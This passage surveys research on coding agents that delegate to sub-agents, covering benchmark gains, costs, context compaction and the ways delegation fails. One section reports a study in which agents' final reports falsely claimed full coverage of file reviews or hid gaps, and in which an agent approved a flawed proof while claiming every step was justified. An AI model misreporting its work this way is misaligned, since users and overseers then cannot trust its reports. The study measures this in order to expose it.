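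The instruction's whole gain came from five tasks, though, including atlas and gittype. On those five, it raised the score by 20 points on average, compared with 19 for sub-agents. On the other ten tasks with scores for both setups, the instruction made no difference on average, while sub-agents added 3.5 points. Choosing the five best tasks after seeing the scores exaggerates the instruction's benefit, but on four of them the researchers ran each setup at least twice and got similar scores each time.

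The instruction also didn't help in other settings. In a different harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower with it on four hard tasks, with one run each. NL2Repo has no original program to run, so Lyu and colleagues told the agent to check every example in the specification instead. The agent's score fell on all four tasks they tried, while sub-agents raised it on three.

Better feedback can also remove the sub-agents' advantage. On the NL2Repo task sqlparse, the researchers gave the agents 93 of the 461 hidden tests and scored them on the rest. In four-hour runs, this raised the single agent's score from 71.5% to 86.7%, level with agents with sub-agents. Without the visible tests, agents with sub-agents had scored 10.5 points higher than the single agent.

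### Do newer models need sub-agents less?

On the 16 hard tasks, the gain from sub-agents fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the newest model working longer before it stops, which leaves less for sub-agents to add. Their per-task scores suggest that this is only part of the story. Ten of the tasks also belonged to the random set, and six did not:

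| Average gain from sub-agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The six added tasks, including atlas | +15.0 | +2.9 |
| Nine of the ten random tasks | +3.6 | +6.3 |
| The tenth, quinn | +18.4 | −28.4 |

On the added tasks, the gain nearly disappeared. On four of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol had stopped early and the instruction had helped a lot. On quinn, one of GPT-6.1 Sol's sub-agents added a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds, which caused many tests to fail. On the remaining nine tasks, the gain grew. Most of these scores come from one or two runs, so the growth may be due to chance, but the scores don't show that sub-agents are becoming useless on hard tasks in general.

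GPT-6.1 Sol also delegates differently from GPT-5.6 Sol. On four of the added tasks, its sub-agents wrote 42% to 72% of the final code, while GPT-5.6 Sol's wrote none. So GPT-6.1 Sol's gain can't come only from extra investigation of the original program.

A smaller test with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code also found gains on hard tasks. On ten randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. Nearly all of the gain came from three tasks, delta, solar and lightningcss, which each improved by 13 to 19 points. On most of the easier tasks, the main agent started at most two sub-agents and the score hardly changed. Sub-agents didn't improve results on ten NL2Repo tasks. In very long runs, restarting a single agent with an empty context can also provide some of the benefit.

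### Three products under time limits

The runs of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code that Li and colleagues compared tell a less favourable story. Each product attempted 354 tasks once with sub-agents and once without, making 2,124 runs at a total cost of $20,780. Besides SWE-bench Verified, NL2Repo and ProgramBench, the tasks came from RepoZero, which asks an agent to rewrite existing code in another programming language, and LoopsBench, which asks for a long series of changes that build on each other. The table gives the share of tasks fully solved, first without and then with sub-agents:

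| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

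The evidence that sub-agents hurt Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified is much stronger than the evidence that they helped it on LoopsBench. With sub-agents, it lost 29 SWE-bench problems that it had solved alone and gained five. On LoopsBench, it went from two solved tasks to six without losing any, but four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. Across all 354 tasks, sub-agents lowered the success rate by a statistically significant 11.9 percentage points for Claude Code and 5.4 for Kimi Code. They raised Codex's rate by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

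Sub-agents did better on benchmarks that require more code. In order of increasing program size, the average change in the share of tests passed across the three products was −8.3 points on RepoZero, 0.0 on NL2Repo, +1.2 on ProgramBench and +4.3 on LoopsBench. Most of the loss on RepoZero came from Claude Code, which dropped by 23.4 points. Without Claude Code, the averages are −0.8, −2.0, +2.5 and +5.1, so the trend doesn't depend on that product. But there are only four benchmarks, and they differ in much more than size.

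Time limits make the ProgramBench results hard to interpret. Claude Code and Kimi Code passed under 2% of the tests with or without sub-agents, and their runs averaged 39 to 40 minutes. The Kimi Code run on seqtk had a 40-minute limit, so most of these runs probably ran out of time. When Lyu and colleagues allowed up to four hours, Opus 5.5 working alone passed 90.7% of the tests on their ten tasks. Opus 5.5 is newer than the Opus 5 that Li and colleagues used, but the extra time must account for much of a difference this large. A short limit especially disadvantages an orchestrator, which needs time at the end to put the parts together.

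Sub-agents rarely saved time in this experiment. Average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Among the 366 cases that a product solved both with and without sub-agents, the run with sub-agents was faster in 28%, and at least a fifth faster in 13%. The three products used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens with sub-agents. Codex, the only one whose overall success rate rose with sub-agents, used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with them and 7.7 million without.

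On SWE-bench Verified, Codex solved nine problems only with sub-agents and nine others only without them. Two runs without sub-agents would also solve slightly different sets of problems, so one run per setting can't establish that the sub-agents made the difference. Li and colleagues, however, take the tasks solved only with sub-agents as a sign that delegation extends what a coding agent can do.

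The researchers also read 131 pairs of runs in which delegation had clearly done better. In one, eight sub-agents prepared the packaging and checks for a text-extraction library while the main agent wrote its core, which cut the time from 12.2 to 7.8 minutes. In another, Codex's main agent and a sub-agent each rebuilt a game environment, and the main agent combined the best parts of both. The result passed 292 of 391 tests, while the single agent's program didn't build. These examples show how sub-agents can help but not how often, because the researchers selected only pairs in which delegation had done better.

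### Requiring an agent to delegate

*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested sub-agents on a task that can take up to 12 hours. The agent has four GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and must write software that serves a large language model to many users at once. Its score is simulated income per GPU-hour. SGLang, a serving system written by people, scored $8.18.

When Zhou and colleagues merely allowed sub-agents, neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol started any. They then required at least five delegated tasks:

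| | Income alone | Income with required sub-agents | Cost alone | Cost with required sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | $7.31 | $10.32 | $55.83 | $101.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | $9.70 | $2.09 | $42.78 | $69.86 |

The two models divided the work differently. Opus 5.5 started six sub-agents and gave each one that wrote or measured GPU code its own GPU to test ideas on. GPT-6.1 Sol reserved the GPUs for the main agent and had 18 sub-agents prepare small improvements to the simple server that came with the task. When one of them advised against rewriting the server, the main agent agreed. In its run without sub-agents, GPT-6.1 Sol had replaced that server with a much faster design within an hour. With sub-agents, it also spent about 28% of its tool calls on coordination and completed only eight full-length tests, compared with 21 when alone.

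Each result comes from a single run, and other runs of the same models cast doubt on the gain from sub-agents. At a lower reasoning effort setting, Opus 5.5 alone earned $11.07 at a cost of $90.77, earning more and costing less than it did with sub-agents. The single-agent run in the table stopped after 7.2 of its 12 hours, so Opus 5.5 may have earned more with sub-agents mainly because it did more work. GPT-6.1 Sol alone earned between $1.55 and $6.29 at lower effort settings. Its $2.09 with sub-agents falls within that range and could reflect a poor run, although the logs do link the result to how it delegated.

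### Separate copies of the files

Sub-agents in Codex and Kimi Code edit the same files, so one can overwrite another's work. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, gave each sub-agent its own copy of the project. Their system, CAID, works as follows:

1. The orchestrator works out which parts of the program depend on which.
2. It assigns each sub-agent a part whose dependencies are ready.
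3. The sub-agent writes the code in its own copy, tests it and submits the changes.
4. The orchestrator merges them into the main version with Git. If they conflict with earlier changes, the sub-agent that submitted them has to resolve the conflict.
5. The orchestrator updates its list of dependencies and assigns the next part.

They tested it on PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce research papers, and Commit0-Lite, where they fill in the missing code of Python libraries. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average scores were:

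| | Single agent | Sub-agents, shared files | Sub-agents, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

In the shared version, the orchestrator told sub-agents to work on different files. That instruction may work well when the project's layout already exists, as on Commit0-Lite, but less well on PaperBench, where the orchestrator has to create the layout first. The differences on Commit0-Lite are uncertain because it contains only 16 libraries.

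CAID scored higher than a single agent with all three models on both benchmarks, PaperBench and Commit0-Lite. The largest gain was on PaperBench with MiniMax 2.5, from 10.5% to 36.1%. CAID cost 1.7 to 4.3 times as much as the single agent and always took longer. On Commit0-Lite, four sub-agents did better than two or eight.

Geng and Neubig argue that a single agent can't make up the difference by working longer, because doubling its limit from 100 to 200 steps barely changed the score. But the single Claude agent averaged only 67 steps on PaperBench and 85 on Commit0-Lite, so it often stopped before even the lower limit. CAID's agents took a combined 168 and 313 steps on the same two benchmarks. As with GPT-5.6 Sol on atlas, a higher limit doesn't help an agent that already treats the task as finished.

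How the orchestrator divides the work can matter as much as the decision to delegate. On the library minitorch, a single agent passed 17.4% of the tests, while one CAID run passed 34.3% and another passed 8.7%. In the better run, the orchestrator assigned a sub-agent to a file that many other parts depended on, which it never did in the worse run.

### Why the results differ

The two largest comparisons agree closely where they test the same product on the same benchmark. With sub-agents, the share of ProgramBench tests that Codex passed was 4.8 points higher in Li and colleagues' runs and 1.2 to 4.7 points higher in Lyu and colleagues' runs. On NL2Repo, the gains were 2.6 and 2.9 points. Codex's token use or dollar cost was roughly three to four times as high with sub-agents.

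The results for Claude Code differ more, probably because it delegated in different ways. Lyu and colleagues let the main agent decide when to delegate, and it mostly didn't split up easy tasks. Li and colleagues switched on Dynamic Workflows, and Claude Code then ran several sub-agents at once for much of a typical run. That leaves less time for the actual repair when the task is short. With Dynamic Workflows on, Claude Code took 27.8 minutes per SWE-bench problem instead of 17.5 and solved fewer problems.

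*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that sub-agents helped most on easy tasks, unlike studies that found the largest gains on hard ones. The team ran their own simple harness on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, three times each, and sub-agents raised the score at three to seven times the cost. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent made only about 20 tool calls per task in this harness. It may have stopped before making easy improvements that the same model made alone in Codex, where it worked for 39 minutes on average at a higher reasoning setting. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

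Samway and colleagues also varied which part of the work the main agent delegated. Using sub-agents only to explore the original program and plan the new one raised the score as much as using them throughout, at half the cost. This fits the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol's sub-agents in Codex helped mainly by investigating the original program. On Commit0-Lite, where the project layout and tests are already available, delegating the coding worked best.

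Cheap sub-agents can also be worth using if they only explore and plan. When Luna did this for a Sol main agent, the team achieved 47.5% of the gain from using Sol throughout, for 13.9% of the extra cost. The team did worse than Sol alone when Luna wrote the code. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, Luna sub-agents brought no gain when the main agent could choose what to delegate.

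## What is lost when a report or summary replaces the full record?

An orchestrator that delegates exploration works from reports far shorter than what its sub-agents read. A single agent also loses information when the harness shortens its context to keep a long task going. In both cases, the value of the report or summary depends on whether later steps need what it leaves out.

### Who chooses what to keep

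The simplest way to shorten a context is to remove old tool output. The harness might replace 3,000 lines of compiler messages with a one-line stub but keep the command that produced them. In compaction and delegation, a model decides what to keep instead.

| Method | Who chooses what to keep | What the chooser knows about later work |
|---|---|---|
| Removing old tool output | A fixed rule, usually based on age and length | Nothing |
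| Compaction | Usually the agent's own model | The goal and any plan, but not what later steps will turn up |
| Sub-agent's report | The sub-agent | Only what the brief and files contain |

Compaction starts when the context reaches a set length, which may happen while the agent is tracking down a bug. A sub-agent writes its report after finishing its part, when summarizing is easier, but it usually has less information about the rest of the task.

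Suppose the orchestrator rebuilding delta asks a sub-agent to find out how the original program chooses its colours. The sub-agent tries dozens of settings. One test uses a colour name that doesn't exist, and the original prints a warning and continues with the default colour. The sub-agent reports that colours come from a configuration file and that command-line options override them, and it names each option. The report is correct and answers the question.

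An hour later, the orchestrator writes the error handling and makes its program stop at unknown colour names, so the hidden tests for this case fail. The sub-agent had no reason to treat the warning as important, and its report gives no sign that unknown names were tested.

A single agent might have done better here. If "error messages" had still been an open item in its plan, it would have had a reason to include the warning in its summary. If the harness had removed only old tool output, the command with the invented colour name would still have been in the context, and the agent could have run it again.

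### How much a shorter context costs

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of shortening a single agent's context, in the same harness they used to test the to-do list. One version never shortened the context, and the run ended with an error if the context outgrew the window. Another removed old tool output, a third did the same but stored the originals for the model to retrieve, and a fourth summarized older messages. The last version combined these methods, removing old output when the context reached 60% of the usable window and summarizing only if the context was still above 85%.

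The table shows success on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over the four models. The first two columns of results are calculations from the published scores.

| Context window | Never shortened | Average of the four methods | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 10.0% | 45.6% | 35.7 |
| 64,000 tokens | 34.3% | 50.2% | 15.9 |
| 96,000 tokens | 45.2% | 50.7% | 5.5 |
| 128,000 tokens | 48.1% | 50.8% | 2.7 |

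Most of the benefit came from avoiding overflow. Without shortening, 78.7% of runs exceeded the smallest context window and 8.7% exceeded the largest. No run exceeded either window with any of the four shortening methods. On Terminal-Bench, the benefit fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

The third column is a better guide to what is lost when the record is shortened. Halving the window from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the success rate by less than a point, although the harness had to remove more text. Halving it again, to 32,000, lowered the rate by about five points. The 550B model's success rate fell the most, from 66.1% with the largest window to 54.8% with the smallest, while the other three models' rates fell by about three points each. The 550B model also had the longest runs, so it probably continued from a shortened record most often.

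None of the four methods was clearly the most accurate. In the smallest window, the 550B model succeeded more often with summaries than with old output removed (58.4% compared with 51.4%), at half the cost, but the 120B model did slightly worse with summaries. The combined method had the lowest average cost at every window size, because removing old output often made a summary unnecessary.

Storing the originals didn't help, because the models rarely retrieved them. In 36 of the 64 settings where the retrieval tool was available, no model called it. With the smallest window, they averaged about one call every two tasks. The 30B model on Terminal-Bench used the tool most, retrieving stored output 4.3 times per task, and solved three fewer tasks than it did without the tool.

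The models may not have needed the stored copies, since a coding agent can usually reopen a file or repeat a command. That would also explain why removing text did so little harm. But an agent has to detect that something is missing before it looks for it. A stub at least marks where the harness removed text, while the report on delta's colours contains no such mark.

### Losing track of what is finished

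An agent can also go wrong after a summary even when the missing facts are still available. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that an agent operates through commands. The apps keep their data, so the agent can look up anything missing from its context. The researchers call their results preliminary.

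In one experiment, they took runs that had included at least one compaction and returned to the agent's last decision, where it had ended the task. They presented this moment to the model MiniMax-M3 with different versions of the history and sampled ten possible next actions for each. With the tightest limit, about 2,000 tokens, the results were:

| History in the context | Ended the task | Ended it in the required form |
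|---|---|---|
| Summary | 44.6% | 37.3% |
| Most recent messages only | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| Full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |

When given the summary, the agent more often kept working after the task was done or added an answer that the task didn't call for. The agent did even better with only the most recent messages than with the full history. This suggests that an agent recognizes the end of a task largely from its last few steps, which a summary replaces with a description.

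A second experiment measured how strongly recent steps influence the next action before and after a summary replaces them. If the agent chooses action a with probability p(a) given the full history and q(a) given a shortened one, the distance between the two is

½ · Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

summed over all possible actions. It is 0 if the agent behaves identically and 1 if it never chooses the same action. After correcting for chance variation, the researchers found an average distance of 0.149 when they kept the previous summary and all the steps since then. It rose to 0.289 when they left those steps out. When the harness put them into a new summary, the distance was 0.233. So by this rough measure, the new summary retained about 40% of the recent steps' influence.

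Min and colleagues then let the agent continue from 590 compaction points, both with the original record and with the summary. With the summary, the first action led to an error about 11 more times per 100 attempts. The agent also repeated more of its earlier commands, especially from the second action on.

These errors may have causes other than missing facts. An agent that has to look up a fact again may act before it does so, and a summary can contain a false statement. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate the effects of missing information, distorted accounts of progress and poor use of information that is still there. The results do show that an agent can behave differently after a summary even when it can still recover every fact.

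Whether summarizing works better than dropping the oldest messages is also less clear than the experiment on ending tasks suggests. On 147 AppWorld tasks, the two methods worked equally well at limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but at the tightest limit, 42.2% of runs succeeded when old messages were dropped and 72.8% when they were summarized. On a separate set of 168 tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens, summaries did better overall because of the hard tasks, where 60.3% of runs succeeded with summaries and 33.3% without them. Recent steps may be enough to recognize that a task is finished, but harder tasks also need information from much earlier.

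### Teaching a model what to keep

A model writing a summary can't know what the agent will need, but its instructions can be improved by studying earlier failures. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same training tasks with and without compaction and selected those that failed only with compaction. Another model compared the full and shortened records to work out what was missing, then revised the summary instructions. A second round examined successful runs for information the agent had never used, so that summaries could leave it out.

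On AppWorld, GPT-4.1 solved 43.5% of tasks with a general summary prompt and 56.5% with the revised one, about the same as its 56.0% with the full history. The longest context per task shrank by about a quarter. But success on hard tasks fell from 39.7% with the full history to 30.2% with the revised summaries. The agent also needed 23 steps per task instead of 16, perhaps because it had to look things up again.

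Min and colleagues tested ACON's instructions with two newer models. They also tested instructions from their own method, TRACE, which judges summaries by what happens immediately afterwards. For 12 compaction points, they generated three summaries each and let the agent continue from every one. A model then revised the instructions to favour summaries that led to fewer errors and repeated commands. Each AppWorld task ran twice, with a limit of 4,096 tokens:

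| History in the context | MiniMax-M3, average success | MiniMax-M3, solved both times | Kimi-K2.7-Code, average success | Kimi-K2.7-Code, solved both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 73.8% |
| Most recent messages only | 63.7% | 53.0% | 58.3% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, ordinary instructions | 71.4% | 59.5% | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Summaries, ACON | 62.2% | 47.0% | 42.9% | 31.0% |
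| Summaries, TRACE | 77.1% | 67.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% |

ACON's instructions did worse here than the ordinary ones from OpenClaw, an existing agent harness. If Min and colleagues used the version written for GPT-4.1, it may not suit other models. But TRACE's instructions were developed with MiniMax-M3 and worked even better with Kimi. They nearly doubled Kimi's success without any change to the model or the limit, so most of the loss with ordinary summaries came from how the model wrote them, not from how short they were. It is unknown whether this holds outside AppWorld, and the limit of 4,096 tokens is far below what current agents use.

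### Checking a summary before using it

Even with better instructions, the model writing a summary has to guess which details the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of wrong guesses. One agent was looking for a first name shared by two people whose mothers also shared a name. It had three candidates and had partly verified Tom, the correct answer, but the summary listed only the other two, so the agent never returned to Tom. In a coding task, the agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone, but the summary recorded the task as removing the function everywhere. About 90% of the failures examined were omissions like the first, which are hard to detect because nothing in the summary is false.

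Slipstream lets the agent continue with its full record while another copy of the model writes the summary. The agent usually completes two to four more steps in that time. A judge then uses those steps as a small sample of what the agent needs, checking whether the summary contains the facts they relied on and would lead to the same plan. If it doesn't, the model repairs the summary before the agent starts using it.

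Compared with ordinary compaction, Slipstream raised success by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp. It also cut running time by 11% to 40%, because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary. When Chen and colleagues tested the parallel work without the judge that checks the summaries, runs were faster but success was about the same as with ordinary compaction, so the gain in success came from the checking.

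A gain of 8.8 points is plausible even though the judge rejected at most 8.5% of summaries, because a run can include many compactions. If each run has five and the judge rejects 7% of summaries, about 30% of runs contain at least one repaired summary.

The check can't detect the loss of a detail that the agent needs only much later. Chen and colleagues found that most errors from bad summaries appeared quickly, 97% of them at the first step on BrowseComp and 88% within three steps on SWE-bench. But they counted the first visible departure from the original course, and an omission that matters a hundred steps later is much harder to trace to its source. The check would probably have missed the loss of the warning about unknown colour names. The experiments also used small models that compacted their coding records at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and their success rates with ordinary compaction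 were 20% to 38% on SWE-bench.

An orchestrator can't check a sub-agent's report in this way, because it never has the full record from which to continue.

### Training an agent to continue from a summary

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, trained a model both to write summaries and to act on them. Their idea is that a good summary leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The training therefore penalizes the distortion

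D = Σ KL( π(· | summary, s) ‖ π(· | full history, s) ),

where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, s is the text since the compaction, and the sum runs over every token the agent writes afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if both versions give the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

Suppose an agent with the full history would check Tom next with probability 0.9 and Declan with probability 0.1. The divergence D is 0.04 if a summary changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and 1.03 if it changes them to 0.3 and 0.7. Training rewards success minus λ · D, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty gives feedback on each summary, whereas the final outcome of a long run reveals little about which summary caused a failure.

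The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents and on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | Context | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Reward for success only | 128,000 tokens, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| None | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 40.7% | 45.8% |
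| Reward for success only | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| RECAP | 32,000 tokens, with compaction | 62.8% | 51.1% |

RECAP recovered most of the difference between the two trained baselines on BrowseComp-Plus and about half of it on SWE-bench. The BrowseComp-Plus result is less certain because the test had only 150 questions and the score varied by several points between runs.

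Jiang and colleagues also applied the two parts of the penalty separately. Feedback on the summaries alone lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.5 points and raised the SWE-bench score by 1.1. Training the agent to act after a summary as it would with the full history raised the scores by 2.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. Using both parts raised each score by more than four points. The agent therefore seems to benefit from learning both to write summaries and to use them, which supports Min and colleagues' suspicion that missing facts are only part of the problem.

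A similar method might improve sub-agent reports, but the comparison would be harder. RECAP can compare an agent's behaviour before and after compaction because the agent once had the full record. To make the same comparison for delegation, researchers would have to give the orchestrator all of its sub-agents' records during training.

### Should agents see each other's full records?

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made a well-known case against relying on short messages between agents. Co-founder Walden Yan published the argument in June 2025 as "Don't Build Multi-Agents", according to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the company's position. Its first principle is that agents should share their full records, not just individual messages. Its second is that "actions carry implicit decisions" (quoted in *Context Engineering*, 2025), which lead to bad results when they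 conflict.

Yan's example was a copy of *Flappy Bird*, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. Suppose one sub-agent draws the background and another programs the bird. Each has to choose a drawing style, a scale and a speed, even if its brief mentions none of them. Both can do what they were asked and still produce parts that don't fit together. They may not mention the problem in their reports, because an agent is unlikely to list choices it made without considering an alternative. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), notes on a session with Yan, compares the loss of information to a game of telephone.

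This argument applies mainly to agents that write parts of the same product. Sub-agents that only look things up don't make design choices that others have to match, though their reports can still leave things out. The argument rests on Cognition's experience rather than a controlled comparison, and Geng and Neubig's coding agents scored higher than a single agent even though they wrote their parts separately.

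Sharing full records also brings back the rereading and clutter that delegation is meant to avoid. Cognition now uses isolation in one of its products for this reason. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of Cognition's April 2026 follow-up to Yan's post, Devin writes code and a separate agent reviews it without seeing the record of that work. The reviewer starts from the changed lines and reads whatever other code it needs.

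Cognition gives two reasons for hiding the record from the reviewer. A short context leaves the reviewer less to overlook, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the original instructions can question a choice the coding agent accepted, such as an insecure method the user asked for. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, 58% of them severe. Cognition doesn't compare this with a reviewer that has the full record, so the figures show that a second review is useful, but not that hiding the record improves it.

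The missing background can also lead the reviewer to object to something the user explicitly wanted, so Devin has to filter the reviewer's comments using the fuller record. This works because the isolated agent only suggests changes, and the agent that knows the history decides which to make. Cognition now says that, in general, multi-agent systems work when extra agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent changes the code.

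In another of Cognition's designs, a small, fast model can query a larger one for advice. Cognition found it best to send the larger model a copy of the full record with a broad question such as "what should I do?", because a weaker model that selects the facts to send may leave out what it has failed to understand. If the record lacks an important file, the larger model should not guess but tell the smaller one to read the file and query it again.

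Cognition has also moved closer to the design that Yan argued against. Since March 2026, a main Devin can divide a large task among other Devins that work in parallel. Each has its own virtual machine and can test its changes before reporting back, according to Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026). The main session resolves conflicts and combines the results. The user can open any sub-agent's session to inspect its work, so the full records remain available without being in every agent's context. But ZenML notes that Cognition still regards communication between agents as an open problem, including how one sub-agent should pass on a discovery that changes what the others should do.

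### Reports that leave out unfinished work

Even a report with accurate findings can mislead if it omits what the agent didn't do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of 100 or more files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report what the review had covered. The files contained planted defects, and every collection fit in the models' context windows.

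In one experiment, three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models did the same reviews with sub-agents either prohibited or required, making 600 runs of each kind. The researchers used the recorded tool calls to determine what the main agent and its sub-agents had read. A file counted as opened if at least one line found only in that file had appeared in any agent's context. They called a final report misleading if it claimed complete coverage when some files were unopened, or simply didn't mention the gap. The last two rows are calculations from their figures:

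| | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports in total | 276 | 183 |
| Reports that admitted a gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegation clearly made the reviews more thorough, although Smyth and colleagues didn't hold token use equal. The share of defects reported rose by about as much as the share of lines read, so there is no sign that many findings were lost between the sub-agents and the final report. The user had asked for defects, so an agent had good reason to pass them on.

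Information about gaps was lost much more often. There were fewer incomplete reviews, so the total number of misleading reports fell by a third. But when a review was incomplete, the user was less likely to find out. Among incomplete reviews, the share that left the gap unmentioned rose from about 20% to 43%, which outweighed a fall from 60.5% to 50.3% in the share that explicitly claimed full coverage.

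Delegation may cause some of this silence directly. A single agent has its own tool calls in context and could check which files it opened. An orchestrator receives only reports, so if a sub-agent skips three files and doesn't report it, the orchestrator may not detect the omission. Smyth and colleagues examined only the final reports to the user, so they can't say how often this happened. But they quote the documentation for Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The reviews that remained incomplete with sub-agents may also have had smaller gaps, which are easier to miss.

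The harness already records every tool call, so a program could attach a list of opened files to each report, and the orchestrator could compare it with the files it had assigned. The list wouldn't reveal errors in how an agent described a file it had read. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof. It also wrote in those runs that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. An orchestrator that received such a report would have to read the proof to find the mistake.

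## How do runs with sub-agents fail?

To find out how delegation goes wrong, Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents from their comparison of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Two annotators independently read each run next to the same product's single-agent run on the same task, and labelled any failures of coordination. Their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.77). They found 804 failures in 650 of the runs, which the researchers sorted into 28 patterns and four categories:

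| Category | Failures | Commonest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | 229 (28.5%) | Too many sub-agents for the time available (154) |
| Managing sub-agents once they start | 233 (29.0%) | Sub-agents ended before they finish (128) |
| Passing on information | 75 (9.3%) | A new attempt that ignores earlier progress (25) |
| Sharing files and other resources | 267 (33.2%) | One agent overwriting another's finished files (120) |

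Three patterns, each with at least 120 cases, make up exactly half of the total. But the counts don't measure how much harm each failure did. In one Claude Code run, the main agent had already finished and checked its program when it began a ten-minute wait for a sub-agent it no longer needed. The run timed out during the wait, but the program still passed all 39 tests.

### Running out of time

A run can fail even when the main agent divides the work sensibly. In Kimi Code's attempt to rebuild seqtk, the main agent split 22 commands among 20 sub-agents, assuming that they could work for up to two hours, although only 22.5 of its 40 minutes remained. Time ran out while it was waiting for them. Two sub-agents had reported back, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes into the run. Of the other 18, five had written source files, but the one responsible for the `seq` command had written nothing. The program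 could start, but it answered a test of `seq` with "unrecognized command" and passed only 92 of 440 tests.

Li and colleagues classify this as sub-agents ended early and consider the delegation reasonable. In other runs, the main agent started more work than could be finished in the time available. While rebuilding tailspin, a program that highlights log files, Claude Code had sub-agents investigate ten areas of the original's behaviour, then started more sub-agents to criticize the findings. This continued until the deadline, and the main agent was left with an incomplete program that couldn't be built.

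These two patterns account for 35% of failures, but how often they occur depends heavily on the time limit. Lyu and colleagues allowed up to four hours, and their ProgramBench runs with sub-agents of the same model averaged 40 minutes, so few can have reached the limit. Someone who can let an agent finish should see fewer of these failures, but would still bear the extra cost.

One remedy is to reserve time for combining the parts. A 15-minute limit on the seqtk batch would have left more than seven minutes to add the finished commands and start on the missing ones. Another remedy is to use each report as it arrives, as Codex can. Li and colleagues name better timing as an open problem but test no remedies. The closest experiment is by Geng and Neubig, who told all the agents in their system that running time would count. On eight Python libraries, this cut running time by 15%, while the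 share of tests passed fell from 55.1% to 54.0%. They didn't test whether a deadline for integration prevents runs from ending with unfinished parts.

### Work that nobody was assigned

In 16 cases, the main agent left out necessary work when it divided the task. This is rare but can make the whole run fail. When Kimi Code rebuilt a library called verifiers, it gave five sub-agents the parsers, scripts, documentation, examples and a test client. None was responsible for the central module, which defines the environments that the rest of the library uses. One sub-agent reported that it couldn't test its work because this module was missing, and the finished library passed no tests.

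A run can also fail when sub-agents do useful work but none of them do the part of the task that takes longest. In Kimi Code's own attempt at tailspin, 17 sub-agents investigated the original program in parallel while no agent wrote the new one. The main agent waited for all their reports, then ran out of time while planning the code, and the run passed none of the 785 tests. Li and colleagues found 40 cases in which the main agent had to finish a round of investigation before the bulk of the work could begin.

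One remedy is to list every part of the product and assign each one to an agent. Geng and Neubig make the orchestrator map the program's dependencies before it delegates, because in early trials agents that divided tasks freely missed important parts. They didn't measure the map's effect separately, and it doesn't guarantee that every part is assigned. In the minitorch run, the orchestrator had a map and still left out a key file. A program could compare the required files with the assignments before any sub-agent starts, which would catch a missing file but not a missing function inside one.

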